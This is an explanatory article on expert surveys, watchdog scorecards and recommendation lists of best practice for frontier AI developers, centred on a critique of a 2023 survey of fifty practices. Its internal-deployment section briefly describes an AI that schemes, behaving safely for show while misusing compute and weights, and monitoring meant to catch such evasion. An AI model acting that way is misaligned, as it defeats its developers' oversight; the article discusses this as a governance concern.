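# Expert surveys and watchdog checklists of best practice for frontier AI developers

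## What these lists are and who writes them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers, watchdog groups and at least one government have published lists of what a responsible frontier developer should do: which tests to run before releasing a model, which outsiders should check the results, how to protect the model from theft, and when to stop. Some of these lists are polls of specialists, some are scorecards that grade companies by name, and some are just arguments for what companies should do.

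The definition of frontier AI is partly a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art, and defines frontier developers as the companies that train such systems from scratch or significantly extend what they can do. This excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. Because the state of the art keeps advancing, a company that stops improving its models can drop out of the category. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, picked nine companies for the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. It kept the Chinese firm DeepSeek for an extra round although DeepSeek had no model near the top ten at the time of selection.

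Older documents use the term "AGI labs" for organisations whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In practice, the term covers nearly the same companies as "frontier AI developers".

### Why 2023 had no settled practice

In May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that best practices for companies trying to build AGI had not yet emerged, partly because the situation was so new. Within a few months, powerful AI systems had reached millions of users and AGI had moved from the fringe into public debate. Some groups were already working on shared rules for developers of large or general-purpose models, but Schuett and colleagues knew of no independent effort aimed at companies trying to build AGI.

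Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI commissioned the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to look for risky behaviour in the model, and all three leading companies already used red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). But practices differed between companies, and Schuett and colleagues could find no public information about some of them. They did not know whether any company assessed risks before training a model, as opposed to before releasing one, and no company appeared to have a chief risk officer or a board committee for risk.

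They also held a workshop on 5 May 2023, where 21 participants discussed the obstacles. One participant distinguished between working out a best practice and getting anyone to follow it. There were no agreed criteria for judging an audit or a test for dangerous capabilities, and no agreed definition of AGI. Practices also take time to refine, and the field was changing quickly. Other obstacles were commercial and legal. A company may accept lower profits for more safety only if its rivals do the same, and it may believe that a less responsible competitor will get ahead. Agreements between competitors can run into antitrust law, and a company that writes down a risk it has found may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The lists are mostly research, which can help with definitions and test criteria but does much less to address competition and legal risk.

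### Three forms of list

An expert survey reports how many specialists agree with statements about what companies should do. In Schuett and colleagues' paper, for example, 51 experts rated 50 such statements. Such a survey measures opinion about practices and does not grade companies.

A scorecard grades companies. Its makers turn each practice into a criterion, or indicator, and collect evidence on how each named company performs. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts give letter grades after reading evidence on 37 indicators. That evidence is mostly public, so a practice is hard to grade if there is no public evidence of it. For instance, the Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft.

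A recommendation list makes the case for a set of actions but does not grade companies on them. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, Karnofsky (2023) urged companies to put more into security and alignment research (work on making models do what their developers intend), avoid hype, and set up governance that can put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Such a list can include actions that outsiders could not easily score. For example, Karnofsky suggested that a company's leaders discuss, well in advance, the circumstances in which they would stop training more powerful models.

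The forms overlap. For example, the scorecard that Zach Stein-Perlman announced in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* began as a list of recommendations. He first collected actions that companies could take to improve safety, then evaluated companies against them.

The writers have varied backgrounds, but several people contributed to more than one of these projects. Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. Karnofsky worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed in his essay that his wife worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. Of the survey's 51 respondents, 25 came from the companies under discussion. Karnofsky also answered the survey, as did Robert Trager and Stuart Russell, who in 2026 sat on the panel that graded companies for the Future of Life Institute. Noemi Dreksler and Markus Anderljung helped write both the survey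 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. The institute takes its indicators for written safety policies from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates such policies, and builds on AI Lab Watch's record of published safety research.

This is probably unavoidable in a young field with few specialists, and it does mean that people who know the subject work on the lists. But when two lists recommend the same practice, their agreement is weaker evidence for that practice than it seems.

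### The practices that recur

A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model could help to cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous one and see how far it gets. They need to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called *elicitation*, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. A *human uplift trial* is a controlled experiment that measures how much access to the model raises people's ability to do damage.

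In *red teaming*, people try to trick the model into doing what it should refuse, or to get around the company's filters, so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find. The survey's statement was that companies should use external red teams before release. Red teaming overlaps a good deal with capability evaluation, but the results can differ, because a very capable model may have effective safeguards and a weak model may lack them.

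A *third-party audit* is broader. Brundage and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit may cover a single model or the way a company makes decisions, and the 2023 survey listed model audits and governance audits as separate items. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors have access to non-public information. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but that reveals little about a model the company uses only in-house, or about how the company decided that a release was safe.

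*Securing model weights* means protecting the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, so one theft can undo many other precautions. Statements in the survey range from modest measures, such as tracking all copies of the weights and requiring two people for critical decisions, to protection that eventually matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies. A related recommendation is to offer powerful models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send queries to the company's servers without ever receiving the weights.

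A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. If tests show that a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the company will take a specified measure, such as tighter security or a narrower release. The strongest such measure is a pause, in which the company stops training or deployment until it can manage the danger. Stein-Perlman (2024) points out in *What AI companies should do* that people who expect warning signs and people who do not can both accept this kind of plan, since the burdensome part applies only if the signs appear. The fifty statements of May 2023 include the ingredients of a safety framework, including dangerous capability evaluations and a pause if the results are bad enough, but not the framework itself.

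*Internal deployment* is a company's own use of a model, often before or without public release. The survey's statement was that companies should treat internal uses, such as writing code, much like external ones, and in particular assess the risks first. Stein-Perlman worries more specifically about AI that helps to develop other AI. It needs access to computing power and model weights, which it could misuse if it were scheming, that is, behaving safely for show while working against its developers' safety measures. Rules for internal deployment therefore tend to include monitoring what the model does and testing whether the monitoring would catch a model that was trying to evade it.

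### Minimum standard, leading practice, ideal conduct

Nearly every item on these lists has the form "companies should do X", such as the survey's statement that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them. The word "should" can express at least three demands. A *minimum standard* is what every developer must do, and falling short of it is a breach. *Leading practice* is the best that some developer already does. *Ideal conduct* is what a fully responsible developer would do, whether or not anyone does it yet.

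To serve as a minimum standard, the survey's sentence needs to specify, as a law or similar rule would, who must hire an auditor, how often, and to check what. Illinois has one version of such a rule. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, an act of July 2026 requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue. A developer could presumably pass these yearly audits while releasing several models between them, whereas under the survey's sentence it would need an audit before releasing each powerful model.

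If the sentence means leading practice, it refers to whatever the most open company currently allows. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence the findings deserve, and they place the best practice as of January 2026 at level 1. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal Brundage and colleagues set for the most advanced developers, auditors see more non-public material, rely less on the company's word, and examine the company as a whole.

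Ideal conduct would include an audit at level 4, where the auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had materially deceived them. Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so even a willing company could not have obtained such an audit in early 2026. Stein-Perlman describes a different ideal that depends less on new technology. By the time AI can triple the pace of research and development, a company would show its risk assessment and deployment plans to outside auditors, answer their further questions, and have them publish a summary with an overall estimate of the risk. Stein-Perlman presents his list as steps that a responsible company should take whatever its competitors do, but he says in a footnote that this step may bring little benefit if only one company takes it.

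A company that lets an outside evaluator test its newest model might lead the industry, yet fail an Illinois-style compliance audit and fall far short of ideal conduct. These readings of "best practice" don't form a single scale, since the Illinois audit checks compliance with a statute and the level-4 audit checks whether the company is telling the truth.

Writers do not always make clear which reading they intend. Karnofsky comes close to leading practice, since he writes that for each of his suggestions he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort. The AI Safety Index uses absolute standards, so the best company in the field can still get a poor grade, although the panel also receives a summary of relevant laws as background. The survey mixes the readings because Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from what companies were doing or planned to do and from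 proposals in the literature. The statements also did not specify a date. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that one respondent may have taken "should" to mean now, and another to mean as AGI approaches, so two people could tick "strongly agree" on audits and still disagree about whether any company was currently at fault.

### From practice to law

The status of a practice can also change over time. Schuett and colleagues offered a simple model in which companies experiment with ways of governing themselves, and best practices emerge from those experiments. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then draw on these practices to write standards, which legislators turn into law. They added that in reality the steps often run in parallel. Their survey was meant to help best practices emerge.

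Karnofsky had described a similar route three months earlier, but one in which standards bodies play little part. The leading companies commit themselves not to build or deploy systems that they cannot show to be safe, and newer companies feel pressure to follow because refusal would put off employees and investors. Governments later write similar principles into regulations and treaties, and perhaps watch for dangerous projects abroad. Both routes depend on companies moving first, and the workshop's worries about rivals apply most strongly to that step.

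By spring 2023 OpenAI had announced plans to commission outside audits, but Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for such audits as nascent, and said that access usually depended on individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Six months later Illinois made audits compulsory without waiting for the standards bodies. A compliance audit is only as demanding as the text it checks against, and Brundage and colleagues had warned that auditing without good standards could become a box-ticking exercise.

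### The main documents, 2023 to July 2026

- **20 February 2023:** Karnofsky publishes *What AI companies can do today to help*.
- **May 2023:** Schuett and colleagues publish their survey of expert opinion on fifty practices.
- **July 2023:** Stein-Perlman compiles *Ideas for AI labs*, a reading list of existing proposals.
- **October 2023:** Stanford researchers publish the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard on openness; a second edition follows in May 2024.
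- **27 October 2023:** The UK government publishes *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, with 42 practices in nine categories, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compare six companies' policies with it in a rapid review.
- **Spring 2024:** Stein-Perlman launches the AI Lab Watch scorecard.
- **21 October 2024:** Stein-Perlman posts *What AI companies should do*.
- **November 2024:** The Future of Life Institute issues the first AI Safety Index.
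- **July 2025:** The second edition of the index appears.
- **By September 2025:** Stein-Perlman has replaced the original AI Lab Watch scorecard with a new one, announced in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*.
- **December 2025:** The third edition of the index appears.
- **January 2026:** Brundage and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Auditing*.
- **6 July 2026:** The governor of Illinois signs the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, describes as largely modelled on earlier laws in California and New York.
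- **July 2026:** The fourth edition of the AI Safety Index appears, and SaferAI updates its ratings of companies' safety frameworks.

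## The 2023 expert survey of fifty practices

Schuett and colleagues, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran their survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023. On average, respondents agreed with all fifty statements. This broad agreement does not lend strong support to later lists, because the researchers hand-picked the experts instead of surveying a representative group, and most of the statements were easy to agree with.

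### Where the statements came from

Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from companies' existing practices, companies' announced plans, proposals in the research literature, and discussions with experts and colleagues. Pre-deployment risk assessment, for instance, was an existing practice, and outside model audits were a planned one. Proposals to audit a company's governance and to report accidents to a shared database came from the literature. The paper contains no rule for choosing among the candidates. The survey's length limited how many statements it could include, and respondents proposed another fifty practices when asked what was missing.

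Each practice was worded as a statement of one or two sentences, nearly always in the form "AGI labs should do X". One statement was that a significant fraction of employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities. Another was that labs should have bug bounty programmes, which pay people who report vulnerabilities. A third was that labs should do rigorous background checks on directors, senior executives and key employees.

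Respondents rated each statement on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") through 0 ("neither agree nor disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). They could also choose "I don't know", and Schuett and colleagues excluded those answers from the means. Thirty statements required an answer. The other twenty were optional, and 36 to 39 of the 51 respondents answered each one.

The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which is about 13 seconds per statement for someone who rated all fifty, including the time spent reading the definitions at the start. That is enough time to react to a principle, but hardly enough to think through how an audit would work or what it would delay.

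### Who answered

Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite by picking sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation. They also added some individuals from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by people's publications and roles, but also considered whether someone was likely to be available and willing. Because they used their judgement instead of drawing names at random (a purposive sample), there is no sound way to calculate a margin of error for "AI experts" in general.

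Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people to take the survey, and 51 replied. The response rate of 55.4% is high for a survey of AI experts. To raise the rate, they sent reminder emails and reminded people again at a workshop to which they had invited the same 92 people.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its sample. The survey team probably missed some leading experts, their invitation list probably favoured people they knew, and those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. The list also leaned strongly towards people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. For a future survey, the paper suggests adding more junior researchers and people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

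Those additions could push the results either way. People who study the risks of AGI for a living have usually already decided that the risks deserve precautions, so a broader sample might well agree less. But an engineer from the nuclear industry might find a statement like "labs should assess risks before deployment" obvious.

The 25 company employees made up 49% of the sample. The paper's breakdown gives 43.9% because people could select more than one sector, and the percentage is a share of all 57 selections. Nobody selected "government", even though several statements concern what companies should tell governments.

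Of the 33 respondents who let Schuett and colleagues publish their names, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic, and none gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta. Some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those last three companies. A large part of the company staff whose views the paper reports, and possibly most of them, therefore worked at Google DeepMind. They also answered as individuals, so a DeepMind researcher who strongly agreed with outside audits was not committing the company to them.

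### What they agreed with

The mean response across all fifty statements was 1.39, a little less than halfway from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Respondents disagreed in only 103 of their 2,285 answers. A majority agreed with 49 of the fifty statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28.

Seven statements reached 98% agreement, or 50 of 51 respondents. Two of them were that companies should monitor deployed systems and their uses, and that they should review research for potential harms before publishing it. The other five head the table below, which also includes the five statements with the lowest means and some from in between.

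| Practice | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither, or don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Evaluate dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.80 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 51 |
| Commission external red teams | 1.76 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
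| Pause development if capabilities are dangerous enough | 1.61 | 47 | 2 | 2 | 51 |
| Build up to security that matches intelligence agencies | 1.40 | 45 | 3 | 3 | 51 |
| Don't open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 1.25 | 43 | 7 | 1 | 51 |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 1.14 | 41 | 7 | 3 | 51 |
| Adopt an enterprise risk management framework | 1.00 | 29 | 3 | 19 | 51 |
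| Treat internal deployments like external ones | 0.97 | 28 | 3 | 5 | 36 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 37 | 5 | 9 | 51 |
| Notify parties whom the model will harm | 0.89 | 20 | 2 | 14 | 36 |
| Let researchers from other companies scrutinise models | 0.72 | 23 | 6 | 10 | 39 |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 0.64 | 21 | 6 | 10 | 37 |
| Notify other companies before deployment | 0.44 | 16 | 5 | 17 | 38 |

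The order of the top few items means little. The first and fifth are 0.14 points apart, with standard errors of 0.05 and 0.09, so a slightly different group of respondents could easily have swapped them. The gap between the top and bottom items, almost one and a half points, is too large to be due to chance.

The lowest scores reflect uncertainty more than opposition. Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support, but just five of the 38 people who rated it disagreed, while 17 took no side or didn't know. For enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for identifying and handling risks, 13 of 51 answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspect that many respondents had never heard the term and say they should have explained it better, so the low rating probably reflects the unclear question more than respondents' views of the practice.

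Four of the five lowest-rated practices require a company to tell outsiders about a model, or show it to them, before release. These outsiders are competitors, a government or people the model will harm. Respondents were much keener on audits and red teams, where the company hires the outsiders. Schuett and colleagues did not ask for reasons, so a lukewarm rating could mean that a practice seemed undesirable or unrealistic. They suggest that notifying competitors may be more feasible than respondents assumed, since OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-4 and Claude on the same day in 2023. But they acknowledge that this may have been a coincidence, and the shared date is weak evidence.

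Schuett and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to look for groups of respondents with similar patterns of answers. The best fit had four groups, but they overlapped so much that they were not very informative. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly. With 51 respondents, only very distinct groups would have shown up.

### The 41 people who did not reply

The survey's response rate was 55.4%, and the 41 people who did not respond may hold quite different views. For example, 98% of respondents (50 of 51) agreed with third-party audits. In the worst case, where all 41 nonrespondents would have disagreed, agreement would fall to 54% (50 of 92). If half of them would have agreed, it would be about 77%.

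Even in the worst case, most of the invited experts supported audits before deployment. The same is true for 16 of the 30 required statements, including the one on pausing, which has a bare majority of 47 out of 92. The other 14 required statements would lose their majority, as would all 20 optional ones. For the optional statements, though, this is weak evidence of how much support they had, because at least a dozen respondents skipped each one.

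The worst case isn't a realistic estimate, because Schuett and colleagues chose the 41 experts who didn't reply for the same kind of expertise as the 51 who did, and busy people ignore surveys for many reasons besides disagreement. It's still plausible that enthusiasts were more likely to reply, in which case the true figures for all 92 are somewhat lower than the published ones. The calculation also can't correct for experts the researchers didn't invite, and a list that favours the researchers' acquaintances seems to me a bigger worry than the missing replies.

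### Did company staff agree more than others?

Schuett and colleagues report a mean of 1.54 for company staff, 1.36 for people in civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) and 1.16 for academics. They found the lead of company staff over each of the other groups statistically significant (p < 0.001), meaning that if the groups held the same views, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand surveys. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *New Survey*, a summary from June 2023, that the experts closest to the technology appeared to agree the most. This would be good news for anyone hoping that companies will adopt the practices voluntarily, because the people who would have to carry them out would also be their strongest supporters.

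The significance claim rests on a Mann-Whitney U test. To calculate U, pair every member of one group with every member of the other, and count the pairs in which the member of the first group gave the higher rating. A tie counts as half. With 25 company staff and 13 academics there are 25 × 13 = 325 pairs, so U cannot be larger than 325. The paper gives a U of 325,295. (The matching digits are a coincidence. U only takes whole and half values, so a misplaced decimal point can't be the explanation.)

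A number that large is possible only if the test compared ratings instead of people. Twenty-five people can give up to 1,250 ratings of fifty statements, and 13 people can give up to 650, which makes as many as 812,500 pairs. Schuett and colleagues say that they tested the overall population of responses across all items. But the test is for two independent samples, as they correctly note, and the ratings aren't independent, because someone who likes to tick "strongly agree" will tick it repeatedly. Fifty answers from each of 13 academics are good evidence about those 13 people, but much weaker evidence about academics in general than single answers from 650 different academics would be.

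How much this matters depends on how alike one person's answers are. Statisticians have a standard correction for it:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between answers from the same person. Dividing the number of ratings by this factor gives the number of independent ratings that would carry the same information. The paper doesn't report *ρ*. If it were 0.2, a modest value chosen for illustration, the factor would be 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the academics' 650 ratings would be equivalent to about 60 independent ones. If each person gave the same answer to every question, *ρ* would be 1 and the 650 ratings would be equivalent to 13.

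The published p-value is therefore too small, though it's impossible to tell by how much. It would be safer to average each person's scores and compare the 25 averages with the 13. Outsiders can't do this, because Schuett and colleagues promised respondents anonymity and have not released the data on who worked where.

The sector figures have other problems. For company staff against civil society, the paper gives a U of 1,106,715, which is too large even for pooled ratings, since civil society also had 13 respondents and the maximum is again 812,500. The means don't match either. An appendix lists each statement's mean rating by sector, and across the fifty statements these average 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, so academics agreed slightly more than company staff on those numbers. Weighting each statement by how many company staff rated it raises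 the company average only to 1.44, still well below 1.54. It isn't clear how the two sets of figures fit together, and the claim that company staff agreed most is too unreliable to use until someone with the raw data explains the difference.

### Pausing and other single items

Schuett and colleagues found no significant differences between sectors on individual statements. The most interesting gap is on pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which is probably the most expensive practice on the list for a company. Company staff gave it a mean rating of 1.4, and the other respondents gave it 1.9.

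That gap is about two and a half times its standard error, which would suggest a real difference if it were the only comparison. But with fifty statements to compare, there is a fair chance that at least one gap that large would appear by luck, so Schuett and colleagues were right to correct for the number of comparisons. With groups this small, though, a real difference could easily fail the corrected test. The researchers warn that significance tests on such samples can be erratic and may lack sensitivity.

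For the 22 respondents in the comparison from outside the companies, the published mean and standard error fit only one set of answers, in which 20 people strongly agreed with pausing and two somewhat agreed. So the two people in the survey who disagreed were either company staff or among the four respondents the comparison leaves out. Most company staff still supported a pause, at least in principle. Their mean score for it was 1.4, slightly higher than their score for having an internal audit team.

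Company staff were also less supportive than other respondents of notifying a government before deployment (0.55 against 1.23) and of registering large training runs with one (0.87 against 1.32). They were much more supportive of scrutiny by researchers from other companies (1.22 against 0.25). Perhaps they trust their peers more than they trust officials, but this is a guess made after seeing the numbers, and a new survey would have to test it.

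### What it means to agree with an abstract statement

Many of the statements are hard to reject because their wording is vague. Few people would deny that companies should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions and take "adequate" measures against espionage. Forty-nine of 51 respondents agreed that a "significant fraction" of employees should work on safety, but someone who took that to mean 5% and someone who took it to mean 50% could both tick "strongly agree" and still disagree about whether a company has enough safety staff.

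Support for risk assessment before deployment as a general principle was a poor guide to support for particular applications of it. Three of the survey's statements called for such an assessment. The general statement had the highest mean score in the survey, 1.90, and nobody disagreed with it. The mean fell to 1.14 for a statement asking companies to repeat the assessment for significant updates to a model they had already deployed, and seven of 51 respondents disagreed. It was 0.97 for a statement asking for the assessment before internal uses such as writing code. Some respondents may have thought updates and internal uses less dangerous, and others may have objected to the extra work.

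Vague wording can't fully explain the high agreement. The statements on audits and red teams both reached 98%, and they are fairly specific about who should do the checking and require it before deployment. But they omit how long an audit should take, what the auditors may see, and what happens if they object.

The survey's statements gave no costs or deadlines, and respondents never had to choose between practices. A company with limited staff and time before its next release might manage only ten of the fifty practices properly. The survey would be little help in picking those ten, because most respondents strongly agreed with 28. Asking people to divide a fixed budget among the practices, or to name the only five they would keep, would have produced a more useful ranking.

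Schuett and colleagues accept that the abstract wording probably raised agreement, and they call the result "a feature, not a bug". They argue that a survey like this is an early step that identifies which practices have broad support in principle. The next steps are to work out the details, which needs longer discussion than any questionnaire allows, and to write them into standards and regulation.

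There were good reasons to ask about general principles first. In May 2023 nobody had worked out the details of most of these practices. If a statement had specified a six-week audit with full access to the model weights, a respondent who disagreed might have been objecting to the six weeks, to the access, or to audits altogether, and the researchers couldn't have told which. The general statements were still informative, because respondents could have rejected outside audits as premature or pointless, and 50 out of 51 did not. A company that refused to commission any outside audit could hardly have claimed that experts were divided on the idea.

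All fifty statements had a positive mean, so the survey gave developers and regulators no clear candidates for ideas to drop. The results also don't help settle disputes over details, which make up most of the disputes between companies and their critics. A company that gives an auditor two days with a model and one that gives an auditor two months can both say that they follow the practice that 98% of experts endorsed.

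### The Unjournal's evaluations

Two years later, on 27 May 2025, The Unjournal published two anonymous evaluations of the survey. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers, mostly in economics and social science, and publishes their reports without accepting or rejecting the papers (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026, *Just Ask the Model*). In *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025) report that both evaluators rated the paper highly and considered it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation.

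The first evaluator's main concern was the sample. According to the abstract of *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), safety-minded people were probably over-represented. This is largely what Schuett and colleagues had said about their own invitation list. (The evaluator also credits the survey with finding support among governments, which it can't have done, since no respondent gave government as their sector.)

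The same evaluator doubted that abstract agreement is much evidence of what people would support in practice. Reinstein and Pacchiardi, in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), quote a fair question from the evaluations, whether respondents would still support red teaming or third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. The survey doesn't answer it. The reply that abstraction is a strength is less convincing here than it is for missing details. A respondent can know that they would accept a month's delay without knowing exactly how an audit should work, so the researchers could have asked about such trade-offs even in 2023.

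The second evaluator was more concerned with the choice of statements. Some came from companies' existing or planned practices, and about half the respondents worked at those companies, so the results may partly reflect respondents endorsing their own employers' practices. The evaluator suggested an explicit rule for which practices to include.

The ratings offer some evidence that company staff were not simply endorsing their employers' habits, since they rated existing practices about as highly as outsiders did. For red teaming, which all three leading companies already practised, the mean was 1.76 among company staff and 1.73 among everyone else. For dangerous capability evaluations the means were 1.92 and 1.91, and company staff were slightly less enthusiastic than outsiders about monitoring deployed systems. They were more enthusiastic than outsiders about a chief risk officer and a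 board risk committee, which none of the companies appeared to have, but not about an internal audit team.

A milder form of the objection still holds. People more readily support an existing practice, because it is clearly feasible and the company that tried it is still in business. Most of the practices at the top of the table were already in use somewhere in 2023. When a survey draws its list partly from what companies already do, those practices will tend to get the strongest agreement, and outside readers may mistake a description of current practice for an independent standard.

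An evaluator also thought the paper claimed too much. Schuett and colleagues wrote that their findings suggest companies need to improve their risk management, but the evaluator could not see how this followed from the results. Ratings of what companies should do can't, by themselves, show what companies fail to do. Schuett and colleagues had a second premise, that the companies did not appear to have risk management structures such as an internal audit team. Together with expert support for these structures, that makes a reasonable argument, but a weaker one than the paper's tone suggests. A company may have an internal audit team without announcing it, and respondents were less enthusiastic about these structures than about most of the practices on the list.

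More broadly, Reinstein and Pacchiardi report, the second evaluator thought the paper should have said more prominently, when stating its results, that agreement with a practice can mean many different things. This seems right, since the abstract and key findings both feature the 98% figure without mentioning how general the statements were. Only the discussion explains that more specific statements would probably have drawn less agreement, and policymakers often read no further than the key findings.

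Schuett and colleagues don't appear to have replied. In July 2026 The Unjournal's list of publications included the summary and both evaluations but no response from them, although it had author responses for several other papers. Little can be inferred from this, since Klotzbücher and colleagues tracked 57 of the organisation's evaluations and found formal written responses to only 16. Schuett and colleagues had also already conceded, in the paper's limitations section, much of what the evaluators said about the sample and the wording.

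In August 2025 Reinstein commented on the post about the evaluations, calling for a similar survey that takes sample selection and question design more seriously. Companies have run evaluations, hired auditors and written safety frameworks since the 2023 survey, so researchers could now show respondents real versions of these practices, with their costs, and ask which ones are good enough.

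## Published lists of what AI companies should do now

The 2023 survey gave companies little help in choosing among its fifty practices. Someone who writes a list alone can leave out most of the candidates, rank the rest and give a reason for each. Readers can argue with those reasons, which they can't do with an average rating. But the list then depends on one person's view of where the danger lies and how soon it will arrive.

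### Karnofsky's advice in 2023

Karnofsky's essay, published on his blog, Cold Takes, begins with alignment research, security and safety standards. He wanted companies to give their safety teams real influence and move their best researchers to alignment. He also wanted more security than commercial incentives justify, because defences good enough for very high-stakes AI could take years to build. He suggested standards in the if-then form that safety frameworks later took. He developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later in 2023, and Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September.

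Karnofsky also advised companies to avoid hype and acceleration. He thought that, by default, companies should put out fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers. Alignment research and security were at an early stage and needed time, while excitement would draw in money and, with it, companies that cared little about the risks. He disagreed with people who said it was too late to avoid hype, arguing that public attention fades quickly and that investment still had a lot of room to grow. Others argued that hype helps society see what is coming, but he feared that most people would learn only that AI is powerful and that people like them should be the ones to build it.

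Karnofsky put better arguments for developing AI quickly in a footnote. The balance of power between countries might get worse, so a worse government might be in the lead if powerful AI arrives later. Computing power will also be more plentiful by then, which might make the arrival more sudden. He gave more weight to the chance, which he put at 10% or more, that transformative AI would come within ten years and the world would be unprepared. He called his view a best guess and did not think the matter clear-cut.

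Much of Karnofsky's remaining advice is meant to prepare a company for safe but very expensive decisions, such as holding back a profitable model. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for that, so he suggested other legal forms, such as a public benefit corporation, which gives directors more freedom to consider society's interests. He also advised companies to pick investors and employees who would accept such a decision, and to warn them that it may come. A company can announce in advance how it would handle hard cases, but he thought these commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write good binding ones.

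He also wanted careful companies to succeed. They need to raise money, recruit and stay capable of building cutting-edge systems, and he compared this to walking a tightrope. He said little about how to do it, since companies will pursue success anyway, so his advice has no rule for cases where caution and success conflict. For example, a company could cite his advice on success to defend releasing a spectacular demo that attracts researchers, while critics could cite his advice on hype. He offered a useful test of companies' claims to be acting for humanity, which is to ask whether the desire for commercial success could justify the same decision. Training a chatbot not to be toxic, for example, is good for business and therefore poor evidence of unusual responsibility.

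Karnofsky was lukewarm about some measures that companies present as benefits to society. He mostly didn't think filters against pornography or misleading images would do much about the largest risks. He thought open-sourcing models could add to the hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also generally opposed companies seeking more government attention for AI, although he thought relationships with policymakers could be good. This last piece of advice has held up the worst, since company leaders now constantly seek that attention.

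Karnofsky disclosed his wife's jobs and equity, but not that she co-founded Anthropic or that he had once sat on OpenAI's board. Fortune (2025) reported that his wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that Karnofsky joined the company's technical staff in January 2025. According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*, his job at Anthropic is designing the Responsible Scaling Policy. These ties are a reason to take more care with the essay's part about success, which is also the part with the least argument behind it. They don't discredit the essay, and its advice about demos goes against any AI company's commercial interest.

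### The conditions on Stein-Perlman's list

Stein-Perlman posted his list on the AI Lab Watch blog in October 2024. He wrote it for responsible companies, and said that demands on other companies should focus on transparency and on becoming responsible. He also assumed that the company acts alone. If all developers acted together, each could accept greater burdens, so a list for coordinated action could be more demanding.

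He wrote that under these conditions a responsible company should take the actions unilaterally. Some are burdensome, but he thought the burden small enough, and the actions important enough, that the gain in safety was worth the loss of competitiveness. He was unsure about two of them, showing risk assessments to outside auditors and preventing misuse. His reason for the second was that misuse "has positive second-order effects". He didn't elaborate, but presumably he meant that a small disaster might persuade governments to prevent a large one.

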